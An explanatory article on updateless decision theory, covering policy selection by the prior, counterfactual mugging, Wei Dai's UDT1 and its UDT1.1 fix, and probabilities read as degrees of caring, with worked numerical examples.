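# Updateless decision theory: choosing policies rather than acts

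## Background: acts, policies and the prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent who follows it asks which overall rule for acting looked best before the evidence came in, then does what that rule prescribes for the evidence it has received. Most theories of choice tell an agent to take in the evidence first and then pick the best act. The two procedures nearly always lead to the same act in everyday decisions, and UDT is interesting because of the decisions where they differ. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set out the first version in August 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence.

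### Expected utility, the prior and updating

The outcome of an act usually depends on facts the agent does not know. The agent therefore gives each possible state of the world a probability and each outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The standard rule is to pick an option whose utility, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, "equals or exceeds the utility of every other option".

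Suppose someone is deciding in the morning whether to take an umbrella. Taking it has a utility of 7 whatever the weather, since she stays dry but has to carry it around. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, leaving it has an expected utility of 5, so she takes it.

Her one-half for rain is her prior, the probability she holds before a given body of evidence. It already reflects years of experience with the local weather, so it is a prior only with respect to the forecast she is about to hear. Suppose the forecast is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry ones. Then the probability of both rain and a forecast of rain is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the overall probability of a forecast of rain is 0.5. The conditional probability of rain given that forecast is therefore 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Updating means replacing the prior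 with such conditional probabilities after the observation. After a forecast of rain, she compares 7 for carrying the umbrella with 2 for leaving it, and carries it. After a forecast of dry weather, she compares 7 with 8, and leaves it.

### Policies

She could also have decided the night before what to do after each forecast. She would then have been choosing a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations and two acts, there are four policies. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which states UDT formally, represents a policy as a function from observations to acts. It counts the agent's memory as part of the observation, so an observation includes everything the agent has to go on at that moment.

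| Policy | After a forecast of rain | After a forecast of dry weather | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | carry | leave | 7.5 |
| Always carry | carry | carry | 7 |
| Never carry | leave | leave | 5 |
| Defy the forecast | leave | carry | 4.5 |

The number of policies grows fast. With three acts and ten observations, there are 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049. Demski and his co-authors concede that a powerful agent could not feasibly choose all its responses in one computation, but comparing the policies still clearly defines which is best.

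Judging the four policies by the prior, before the relevant observation, is called ex ante evaluation. Comparing the two acts after the forecast is ex post evaluation. An updateless agent keeps evaluating policies by the prior even after the observation arrives, while an updateful agent evaluates acts by conditional probabilities. Here she follows the forecast whichever kind of agent she is, because doing so is the best policy in the table and also the better act once she has updated.

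### When the two methods agree

The agreement has a simple source. For the umbrella, the ex ante value of a policy splits into one term for each forecast:

value of the policy = P(rain forecast) × value of the response to it + P(dry forecast) × value of the response to it

Each response appears in only one term, so she can maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately. The factor of 0.5 in front of a term does not affect which act is best within it. The updateful agent also maximizes within a single term.

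For this to work, what happens after one observation must not depend on what the agent would do after another. Demski and his co-authors split this requirement into two conditions. A choice made after one observation must have a negligible effect both on expected utility in the other branches and on how probable the branches are. When both conditions hold, an updateless agent acts just as if it had updated. They credit Dai with a similar point in a November 2009 post.

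Dai had already given an example in his founding post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A program must predict, before each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls, how likely the next ball is to be red. Its score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The program never updates explicitly. It searches for the mapping from past draws to predictions that has the best average score over all possible orders of drawing, and it should find that this mapping is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. In Dai's sample run, the first prediction is 1/2 and the second, after a red ball is drawn, is 4/9, which is also what conditioning on the draws would give.

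The first half of the requirement is easy to violate. Suppose a neighbour who knows the umbrella-carrier's habits brings her a present worth 6 on mornings with a dry forecast, but only if she would leave the umbrella at home after a forecast of rain. Never carrying it now has an ex ante value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (8 + 6) = 8, which beats the 7.5 for following the forecast. But on a morning with a forecast of rain she gets no present either way, and carrying the umbrella is still worth 7, compared with 2 for leaving it at home.

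The second half fails in a blackmail case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). A researcher who can perfectly predict an artificial trading agent has written a virus that will cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. He is risk-averse and releases the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs the agent less than refusing. But an agent whose policy is to refuse never sees the virus, so the policy changes the probability of the observation it responds to.

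The updateful agent cannot do better than the updateless agent by the ex ante measure in either story, because the behaviour that updating produces is itself one of the policies being compared. The arithmetic does not settle whether an agent who has seen the evidence should still use the ex ante measure.

The agreement also depends on the agent having a single prior. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) considers agents who hold a set of probability distributions and choose the option with the best worst-case expected value. Suppose our umbrella-carrier is sure that it rains half the time but has no idea whether the forecaster is any good, and the umbrella is now so heavy that carrying it is worth only 4. Before hearing the forecast, never carrying the umbrella guarantees her an expected value of 5. Always carrying it gives 4, and following the forecast gives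 2 if the forecaster is always wrong. She therefore plans to leave it at home. Once she hears a forecast, however, the conditional probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case for leaving the umbrella is now 0, so she carries it. The paper proves that some optimal advance plan ignores the observation whenever, for each probability of rain she considers possible, she cannot rule out that the forecast is worthless. This conflict between plan and act arises even without a neighbour or a blackmailer. UDT in its usual form assumes a single prior and expected utility, so it does not face this problem.

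### Causal and evidential decision theory

The question of what counts as a consequence of an act is separate from the question of how to weigh the evidence, and is usually illustrated with Newcomb's problem. The problem involves a predictor, a party whose behaviour depends on a reliable forecast of what the agent would do. The agent may take a closed box alone or together with an open box holding $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it forecast that the agent would leave the open one.

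Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. In Newcomb's problem, the closed box already either contains $1 million or is empty, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes, which yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box in either case.

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood describes evidential decision theory (EDT) as the most prominent rival to CDT in recent philosophical debate. EDT ranks acts by what they are evidence for. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the million is inside, so an agent who follows EDT leaves the $1,000.

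CDT and EDT, as philosophers normally apply them, are both updateful. If the closed box is made of glass and the agent can see the million, taking one box is no longer evidence of anything the agent cares about, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both. The essay *On Functional Decision Theory* defends that choice as rational, while granting that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and most who take both leave with $1,000. But a follower of CDT can instead rank whole policies by what adopting them would cause. Soares and Fallenstein describe such a variant and find that it refuses the blackmailer.

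Dai's theory therefore combines two ideas. The first is to choose policies by the prior. The second concerns what depends on the agent's choice. Dai asks what follows if the agent's decision algorithm returns a certain output on a certain input. The consequences include whatever any other program does because it runs the same algorithm or a logically equivalent one. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. A follower of CDT treats the copy's choice as fixed, with some probability p of cooperation. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. A follower of UDT treats the two outputs as one, compares 2 with 1, and cooperates. A prediction can likewise depend on an act that the agent has not yet performed,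 because the predictor has in effect worked out what the algorithm returns. Nobody had a fully satisfactory account of such logical dependence when Soares and Fallenstein wrote, and Dai's post relied on an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" to handle it.

### Dynamic inconsistency

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it wants beforehand to do something that it later rejects. A person who sets an alarm at night, intending to get up, and switches it off at seven is inconsistent because their preferences changed overnight. In the cases that matter for UDT, the agent's preferences stay the same and it has only learned something new. Before the virus came out, the agent facing the blackmailer would have liked to be sure of refusing, but an updateful agent that sees the virus prefers to pay.

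The essay *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defines dynamic consistency more sharply. A plan is rationally choosable if it would be a rational choice from among all the possible plans for the relevant sequence of acts. It is rationally implementable if, at each point of choice, the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes. Dynamic consistency requires that the choosable plans be the same as the implementable ones. In the plain umbrella problem, following the forecast is both choosable and implementable. With the generous neighbour about, never carrying the umbrella is choosable, but an updateful agent cannot rationally implement it.

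One can respond by denying that the earlier standpoint has any authority over the later one. Standard decision theory in effect does this, since it requires agents to privilege the perspective they have when they decide, as Greene (2013) points out in *Rationality and Success*. UDT instead gives the authority to the prior.

### A short history

Philosophers discussed the problem for decades before it had its present name. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* starts with Robert Nozick's discussion of Newcomb's problem in 1969. In 1994, David Gauthier argued for making decisions by choosing among global policies. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described agents whom standard decision theory leads, step by step, into disaster because they cannot bind themselves in advance. They still defended the theory, arguing that a disaster does not count against a decision rule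 if it strikes only agents who cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham argued that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory, and suggested giving it up.

Meacham's paper is dated May 2009. Two months earlier, on 19 March, Vladimir Nesov had posted *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) on LessWrong. In this puzzle, a predictor asks for $100 if a fair coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, pays $10,000 only to those who would have paid on tails. Dai's post followed on 13 August. He wrote it partly out of impatience, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had been alluding to a "Timeless Decision Theory" without publishing it. Dai tried to build a coherent alternative from the ideas being discussed on the forum. The name "updateless" came later. On 18 February 2010 Dai published a correction. His first version, now called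 UDT1, optimized one response at a time and could fail to coordinate those responses. The revised version, UDT1.1, optimizes the whole policy at once.

The later work is more formal and more scattered, and some of it connects UDT to older results in game theory. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that, in a class of problems with imperfect memory, every ex ante optimal policy also satisfies CDT, given suitable beliefs about which of several indistinguishable moments the agent is in. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) looks for similar results in a broader framework that can include predictors. In both cases, a policy satisfies CDT if an agent who expects to follow it at every other moment can find no better act at this one. This condition is weaker than optimality, because a policy that can't be improved one act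 at a time may still be worse than a quite different policy.

Other work examines whether an updateless agent would want to remain updateless. Demski and his co-authors wrote in March 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had published a theorem on this for UDT. They gave several, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

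## Counterfactual mugging: whether to pay after the coin has landed

When the umbrella-carrier had a generous neighbour, what she received after a dry forecast depended on what she would have done after a forecast of rain. Nesov's puzzle reduces the problem to that structure. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it works out whether the agent would have paid on tails, and if so, gives the agent $10,000. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the $100.

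Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* rules out several easy answers. The agent knows that the predictor is honest, will never meet it again, and cannot change anything else by paying. It also learned of the game only after the toss. With earlier notice, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused, which would have made paying $100 after tails the cheaper option. A postscript makes the coin deterministic, so the agent cannot reason that a copy of it receives the $10,000 in half the branches of a quantum universe.

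### Before and after the toss

Before the toss, a policy of refusing is worth nothing, since no money changes hands on either side of the coin. A policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

After tails, the agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing. Neither this calculation nor the one made before the toss contains a mistake. They differ in the probability they use for heads, which is one-half before the toss and zero after tails.

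Paying can be the better policy even when the prior probability of tails is well above one-half. If that probability is p, the policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × 10,000 − p × 100 dollars. This is positive whenever p is below 100/101, or about 99%, so an updateless agent pays in all those cases. An agent that was 95% sure of tails beforehand should still have planned to pay, because the policy was worth 500 − 95 = $405. After seeing tails, an updateful agent in effect uses the same formula with p = 1.

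These sums treat dollars as utility, which is harmless unless $100 is a serious loss to the agent. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), another LessWrong post, avoids this problem by making the possible gain and loss 1,000 units of utility each, so the threshold for p is exactly one-half. The post also replaces the coin with a marble in an urn. The predictor pays out if the marble is red and collects if it is blue. The agent has spent years gathering evidence about the colour, and its estimate has risen and fallen over that time. Whether it should pay now depends on which of its past estimates goes into the formula. UDT takes the prior as given, so it doesn't settle which estimate to use, and this matters more when the game repeats.

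The predictor can also be much less accurate than Nesov's. Suppose it is equally accurate about agents who would pay and agents who would refuse. It will sometimes mistakenly give the $10,000 to refusers and withhold it from payers.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4,950 | $0 |
| 90% | $4,450 | $500 |
| 60% | $2,950 | $2,000 |
| 50.5% | $2,475 | $2,475 |
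| 50% | $2,450 | $2,500 |

With a fair coin and these stakes, paying is the better policy as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.5%, so a fairly good judge of character would be enough for the puzzle to work. This accuracy must make payers more likely than refusers to receive the prize. A predictor who forecasts that everyone will pay is right about all the payers, but gives nobody a reason to pay, because refusers would receive the prize too.

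The argument for paying requires a predictor that commits itself to the game without using its knowledge of the coin, as a commenter on Nesov's post noticed. A trickster who looks at the coin first and mentions the game only after tails will never pay anyone $10,000, so a policy of paying loses $100 at every encounter. Nesov excludes this case by stipulating that the predictor is honest, but it would be the most likely explanation if a stranger told such a story in the street.

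### Why CDT and EDT refuse

A follower of CDT refuses because paying would lose her $100 and bring about nothing good. A follower of EDT refuses for the same reason that she takes both of Newcomb's boxes when the normally closed one is transparent. After tails, paying is not evidence of anything she wants, because her chance of receiving $10,000 is zero whether or not she pays. She therefore also compares −$100 with $0. Before the toss, however, both would have signed Nesov's contract.

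Several commenters tried to justify paying without giving up updating. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running an exact simulation of the agent, in which it announces that the coin has landed tails. An agent who hears this announcement can't tell whether it is the real agent after tails or the simulated one after heads. If it gives each possibility a probability of one-half and wants the real agent to have the money, then paying is again worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so even an agent that follows CDT would pay.

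This works for some predictors, but it requires strong assumptions. The predictor has to run a simulation detailed enough for the agent to wonder whether it is inside one, though it might instead have studied the agent's character. The simulated agent, which may exist for only a minute, has to care how much money the real agent ends up with. Whether to pay also depends on how many simulations there are and how the agent divides its probability among them. The argument also makes the agent unsure that the real coin landed tails, although in the original puzzle the agent is certain of this.

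### Arguments for paying

Most defenders of paying start from the policy the agent would have chosen before the toss. Anyone who heard of the game then would want to be the sort of person who pays, and one commenter concluded that they had therefore better pay when asked. This argument has to rest on the policy's expected value before the toss, not on regret. Another commenter showed this by swapping the sums, so that the predictor asks for $10,000 on tails and pays $100 on heads. A refuser who sees heads and gets nothing will wish it had been a payer, but the policy of paying loses $4,950 on average, so refusing was the right policy.

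An opponent can answer that the agent never chose a policy, because it did not know about the game, and that it is not committed to paying just because it would have made that commitment. In Newcomb's problem, someone who acts as though she had committed herself to taking one box gets a million dollars, whereas in the mugging, acting after tails as though she had committed herself to paying loses her $100.

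The defender's best response is that a reader thinking about the puzzle today has not yet met any such predictor, so planning to pay is better for her than planning to refuse. The same reasoning should then settle whether she pays tomorrow, since neither her goals nor her understanding of the game will have changed. A theory that endorses the plan but rejects the act gives two answers to one question. This argument seems right for future muggings. It is weaker for an agent who had never considered anything of the kind before the coin landed, because that agent has no earlier verdict to contradict. The defender then has to say that the agent should act on the verdict it would have reached if it had considered the case earlier, which is close to what the opponent denied.

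Another argument for paying compares results. If a thousand payers each play once with separate coins, about 500 receive $10,000 and about 500 lose $100, for a total gain of roughly $4.95 million. A thousand refusers get nothing. But the winners all saw heads. Among agents who saw tails, every refuser is $100 ahead of every payer. Nesov ended by asking whether giving up the money for a merely counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning". The averages don't settle that question, because he was asking whether the heads cases should be included in the average at all.

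A symmetric version of the game, which LessWrong writers call the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, compares paying with refusing without averaging over the coin's two outcomes. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
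| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |

After either result, refusing saves the agent $100 and doesn't change how it would respond to the other result. However the coin lands, an agent who always reasons this way gets nothing, while one who always pays gets $9,900. So an agent that ignores what it would have done in the other case can be guaranteed to do worse in the actual world. Some updateful agents avoid this loss. A follower of EDT who thinks that she would respond to heads and tails alike will treat paying on heads as evidence that she would have paid on tails, so she will pay. A defender of refusal can also point out that the payer is rewarded in the actual world in this version, but not after tails in Nesov's. The symmetric game shows that counterfactual choices can affect actual payoffs, but it doesn't settle whether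 an agent should care about a payoff that is itself counterfactual.

A side bet has a similar effect. Suppose the agent can bet on the coin at even odds before the toss. A payer who puts $5,050 on tails ends up with $4,950 whether the coin lands heads (10,000 − 5,050) or tails (5,050 − 100). More generally, whatever bet a refuser makes, a payer can make another that leaves them $4,950 better off than the refuser however the coin lands. But an agent who can place this bet knows about the game before the toss, and nobody disputes that such an agent should bind itself to pay.

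The last argument treats the agent's possible selves as parties to a pact. The self who sees tails gives up $100 so that the self who sees heads can have $10,000. Before the toss, neither knows which it will be, and both would agree to these terms. Insurance is similar in that a homeowner whose house does not burn down doesn't ask for the premium back. But the homeowner signed a contract, and the neighbours whose houses did burn down exist. If the coin landed tails, the self who sees heads does not exist, so it cannot thank the payer or enforce the agreement.

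One commenter illustrated the intuition behind the pact with an everyday story. The last two tickets in a lottery are on sale for $100 each, and one of them must win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Most people would probably pay him, and the ticket's expected value was $5,000 when he bought it. But you will see Bob again, and you want him to do such favours in future. He would also have given you a winning ticket without first predicting whether you would have paid for a losing one. Nesov's puzzle excludes all the ordinary reasons for paying Bob, so people's willingness to pay him is weak evidence about what to do when the predictor asks.

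### Arguments for refusing

The basic argument for refusing is that the agent lives in a world where the coin landed tails, and paying there costs $100 and brings no later reward. If the heads world is not real, nothing that would have happened there can make up for the loss.

Learning that the coin was deterministic and could never have landed heads does not weaken the case for paying. The policy's expected value used a probability of one-half because the agent did not know how the coin would land, and determinism does not change that. A commenter gave the example of a predictor who will toss the coin in a thousand years, has already foreseen tails, and asks for the $100 now. The ex ante expected value is the same as before. By the same reasoning, the predictor could replace the coin with a mathematical fact that the agent has not worked out, though that case has further difficulties.

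Some commenters objected that an agent who pays is ignoring evidence, since it has learned how the coin landed and rational agents are supposed to use what they know. This objection is partly mistaken. An updateless agent does respond to tails, since it hands over money only then, but it still counts the heads world when it evaluates policies. Those who would refuse to pay must therefore be objecting that an agent should stop counting a world it knows to be unreal.

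A policy of paying Omega may also forfeit rewards from other predictors. A commenter invented "No-mega", who never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let n be the prior probability of meeting No-mega, and 1 − n that of meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − n) × $4,950, and refusing is worth n × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if n is below about 33%. The usual answer in the discussion was that the puzzle stipulates Omega, and that anybody can invent a third predictor who punishes refusers and cancels out No-mega. An updateful agent can ignore No-mega once it meets Omega, but an updateless agent can't, because it keeps the prior in which No-mega had some probability. It is justified in paying Omega only if that prior makes predictors who reward payers more likely, or more generous, than those who reward refusers.

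Raising the stakes also makes paying harder to accept. In one commenter's version, the predictor would have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, so the predictor asks the agent to murder fifteen people. The ex ante calculation can still favour complying if the benefit is large enough. Another commenter replied that anyone who seems to be in this situation is more likely to have gone insane. That is a good reason not to act on the calculation in practice, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong for someone certain of the facts.

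The two sides agree on all the numbers but disagree about whether the heads world should still count when the agent knows that it did not happen.

### Probabilities as degrees of caring

Four months after his founding post on UDT, Dai suggested a way of thinking about probability on which the coin's other outcome could still count. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) lists four things that the weights on possible worlds might mean. The first, ordinary view is that only one world is real, and the weights express beliefs about which one it is. The second is that all possible worlds are real, and the weights express beliefs about which of them the agent is in. The third is that some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. Dai leaned towards the fourth, that all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

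Dai's main reason was that all four readings involve an arbitrary choice. A prior for an agent that has observed nothing should express complete ignorance, yet any particular prior seems to contain some information. His example is a prior that favours worlds a short computer program could generate. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and an agent with no information has no grounds for preferring one language to another. An arbitrary value is easier to accept than an arbitrary belief about the world, because people are allowed to care about whatever they care about. Dai conceded that this may only add another hard problem to those we already have about values.

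On the caring view, the value of a policy π is a weighted sum over worlds:

V(π) = Σ c(w) × U(w, π)

Here c(w) is how much the agent cares about world w, and U(w, π) is how well that world goes if the agent follows π. Updating sets c(w) to zero for every world that does not fit the observation. This makes sense if c(w) is a degree of belief, because seeing tails shows that the heads world is not the actual one. If c(w) is a degree of caring, the agent learns from seeing tails only which world it is in, and therefore which part of its policy to carry out now. This gives it no reason to stop caring about the heads world, just as arriving in one city is no reason to stop caring about people in another. The weights therefore remain at one-half each, and the agent pays for the same reason as before the toss.

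The two readings are also hard to tell apart from an agent's behavior, because the formula always multiplies a world's weight by its utility. An agent that gives heads half as much weight but counts everything that happens there as twice as important will rank all policies the same way. In ordinary cases like the plain umbrella problem, an agent that keeps its weights also acts just as if it had updated, so Dai describes updating as an approximation to UDT that works in most situations.

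The view does not prove that everyone should pay. Someone may care only about worlds that fit what she has seen so far, so that her concern shifts with each new observation. Her earlier self would find her values strange and would have paid to prevent the shift, but they are coherent at any one time. She is an updateful agent described in terms of what she cares about, and she refuses to pay. Dai's reading therefore explains how a person could sensibly give up $100 for the sake of a world she is not in, but it gives no reason to care about that world to someone who doesn't.

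The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has defended a stronger version, in which there is no fact about which possible worlds exist more than others. He cares about creatures living happily in a simple mathematical world even if nobody runs that world on a computer. He cares more about simple worlds than complicated ones, and he prepares for simple things to happen because his choices matter more to him in those worlds. One way to get such weights is to care equally about every infinite string of zeros and ones, read as a program. A world whose program takes n bits then gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the fraction of strings that begin with that program. A world with a 10-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. The choice of programming language is arbitrary here too.

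Garrabrant has also argued that updatelessness weakens the case for the weighted sum. The usual arguments for expected utility rely on the independence axiom, which says that an agent who prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Suppose A is keeping $100 after tails and B is paying it. An agent might well prefer A if nothing else were at stake, but adding the heads world does not add the same C to both options, because what happens there depends on the choice between A and B. In his view, arguments for the axiom assume that an agent stops caring about worlds where it would have observed something else. One can still rank whole policies by expected utility, as UDT normally does, but this needs a different justification.

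### Taste and observed frequencies

*what does probability really mean*, a LessWrong post from December 2022, says many people seem to prefer the caring view, but expresses reservations about it. The most natural worry is that the view makes probabilities a matter of taste. A commenter on Dai's post asked whether a creationist and an atheist would then differ only in what they like, and why people shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior that puts all the weight on worlds where everything turns out well.

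Dai replied that people do not choose these weights at will, any more than they choose to assign infinite utility to everything. He asked whether the commenter would put all their money into lottery tickets if they had conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real. If not, they already care about the worlds where the tickets lose. This is a fair description of most people, and the commenter granted that it was a good point, but we can't use it to persuade someone who really does have the strange weights.

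*Probabilities are not the right concept*, by David Matolcsi, uses an example against the idea that probabilities are merely subjective credences, and it is equally awkward for the caring view. If a friend thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room, it seems wrong to treat this as a matter of taste, like preferring vanilla to chocolate. The friend has looked into thousands of rooms without finding Bigfoot. On the caring view, to justify betting on Bigfoot now, he must have cared a great deal from the beginning about worlds in which no room contains Bigfoot until this one. Those weights are bizarre but consistent. We can't simply appeal to simplicity to reject them, because, as Matolcsi points out, the laws of physics plus a Bigfoot next door make a very short program in some contrived programming languages.

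The view also has to explain why observed frequencies should guide action, and it can do this up to a point. Suppose an agent cares equally about two kinds of world, one where a certain coin lands heads 90% of the time and one where it lands heads 10% of the time. Within each kind, the agent cares about each sequence of tosses in proportion to its probability. The agent then sees nine heads and one tail. That sequence has 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as much weight in worlds of the first kind as in worlds of the second. What the agent does after seeing the sequence matters only in worlds where the sequence occurs, so the best policy is to bet heavily on heads. The agent thus learns from the tosses without changing its weights.

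But the result depends on how the agent distributed its caring within each kind of world. An agent that cared equally about every possible sequence of tosses would bet at even odds forever, even after the nine heads, because whatever tosses it had seen, it would care as much about the sequence that continues with tails as about the one that continues with heads. The ordinary view of probability has a version of this problem, since some priors also make learning impossible. Someone who holds the ordinary view can at least say that such a prior is a bad guide to which world is real, but defenders of the caring view can't. They can reply that evolution produced creatures whose weights let them learn from experience because creatures with the other kind of weights died out. However, those creatures died out in worlds where the past is a good guide to the future, so their extinction doesn't explain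 why those worlds should get most of the weight.

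## Two buttons and an erased memory: from UDT1 to UDT1.1

An agent facing Nesov's predictor decides only what to do after tails. Its policy consists of that single response, so choosing the best response is the same as choosing the best policy. The two can differ when the agent must choose an act for each of two different observations and the payoff depends on both acts together. UDT1, Dai's 2009 algorithm, chooses wrongly in some of these cases, and he replaced it six months later.

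### The agent as a program

Dai models the agent as a computer program, S. Its input is a string that holds all its memories and sense data, and its output is its decision. The world is a larger program that calls S as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. To evaluate an output, S works out how the world program would run if every call to S with the current input returned that output.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* includes a short program for counterfactual mugging. In Dai's program the request for money comes after heads and the prize after tails, but the two are swapped here to match Nesov's version. The agent starts with $100. After tails, the world program runs S on the input "tails" and takes the $100 if the output is to pay. After heads, it runs the predictor, which works out what S returns on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the answer is to pay. The output of S on "tails" therefore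 affects both branches. If the predictor is perfect, the expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing, as before. So S pays, without ever setting the probability of heads to zero. It can leave a branch out of the calculation only if nothing in that branch depends on its output.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), restates the algorithm with all its parts listed. There is a sequence of world programs, a set of inputs, a set of outputs, and a utility function U over the ways the programs might run. Let E be one complete description of how they all run. A function M then gives the probability M(X, Y, E) that they run as E describes if the algorithm returns output Y on input X. After receiving X, the algorithm returns the Y with the highest value of

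EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum is over all the descriptions E. M is Dai's "mathematical intuition", and McAllister leaves its workings as open as Dai did. Demski and colleagues write the same rule more briefly. If π\*(o) is the agent's response to observation o, then

UDT1: π\*(o) = the act a that maximizes E[U | π\*(o) = a],

with the expectation taken by the prior. The definition looks circular, since π\* appears on both sides, but a program can be written so that it refers to its own code.

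### Where UDT1 presses the wrong button

Demski and colleagues illustrate the flaw with two buttons. An experimenter asks the agent to press red or green, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and asks again. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and pressing one of each pays nothing. The agent always knows these payoffs and which try it is on.

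Green twice is obviously best. But an agent following UDT1 on the first try chooses only its response to "first try", and has to estimate what it will do on the second. Let q be the probability it gives to its other press being red. Pressing red is then worth 5q dollars and pressing green 10(1 − q), so it presses red if

5q > 10(1 − q), that is, if q > 2/3.

At q = 0.8, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2, so the agent presses red. On the second try it repeats the calculation from the same prior, presses red again and collects $5. Its pessimistic prediction about its own behaviour turns out to be accurate, so a better record of that behaviour would not correct the mistake.

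This calculation assumes the two presses are independent, which UDT1 doesn't require. Because the agent conditions on its own response, pressing green can be evidence that it presses green the other time too. Let r be the probability that the other press is red given that this one is red, and g the probability that the other is green given that this one is green. The agent presses red only if 5r > 10g, so it always presses green if g is above 50%. UDT1 fails only if the agent sees little connection between its two responses, but nothing in UDT1 rules out such a prior.

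If the agent could not tell the tries apart, it would have only one response to choose, worth $10 for green and $5 for red, and UDT1 would choose correctly. The mistake is possible only because the agent is told which try it is on, though that information ought to be harmless.

### Choosing the whole policy

Dai had expected coordination to take care of itself. In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010), he wrote that he had been assuming the best overall strategy would somehow fall out of optimizing each local act, because UDT1 takes account of logical correlations between different instances of the agent. His new version drops that assumption:

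UDT1.1: π\* = the policy π that maximizes E[U | π\* = π].

With the buttons, the agent compares green twice ($10), red twice ($5) and the two mixtures ($0), and presses green. The probability q is no longer needed, because a policy fixes both presses. In McAllister's version, M takes a mapping from inputs to outputs instead of a single input and output. The algorithm finds the best mapping before any input arrives, and then only has to look up its response. One comment under Dai's 2009 post already contains nearly this idea. In it, the program returns the output its creator would have listed for the input received, if the creator had had the time and computing power to write a table of the best output for every possible input.

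In Dai's own counterexample to UDT1, a predictor makes two copies of the agent and numbers them 1 and 2. Each copy learns its number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Together they receive $20 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will make the same choice, since they run the same program, then A and B are both worth nothing. If it assumes that copy 2 will make the opposite choice, both are worth $20, and if it considers the two equally likely, both are worth $10. The options tie in every case, so the program needs a fixed rule for breaking ties. If the rule is, for example, to take the first option in alphabetical order, both copies choose A and get nothing. Under UDT1.1, each copy compares the same four policies and finds that two of them are worth $20. The same tie-breaking rule leads both copies to the same policy, A for copy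 1 and B for copy 2, and each carries out its part.

One defender of UDT1 on LessWrong disputed that this was a bug in the algorithm. M could assign certainty to A earning copy 1 $20 and B earning it nothing, and to the reverse for copy 2. The copies would then choose differently, and M's predictions about the money would be correct. An opponent called this cheating, because it picks the strategies first and relabels them as mathematical intuition. The opponent seems to have the stronger argument, since such an M must already contain the coordinated plan, while UDT1.1 at least describes a way to find one. But until someone specifies M, nobody can prove that a good M would fail to coordinate.

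Dai's repair requires a lot of computation. The number of policies is the number of acts raised to the power of the number of observations. An agent whose memory holds just 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible observations. If it has two acts to choose from, the number of policies has more than 315,000 digits, whereas UDT1 compares only two acts for the observation at hand. Demski and colleagues find UDT1 the more realistic model for this reason, though their theorem on self-modification has to assume that UDT1's coordination problems don't arise. A later variant, UDT1.01, starts from the fact that an agent cannot plan for every observation.

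### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed a close relative of UDT, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses how it would like all instances of its decision function to behave. According to LessWrong's wiki page on UDT, FDT lacks the correction made in UDT1.1. As published, FDT selects an output only for the present observation, so an FDT agent can fail the button problem in the same way.

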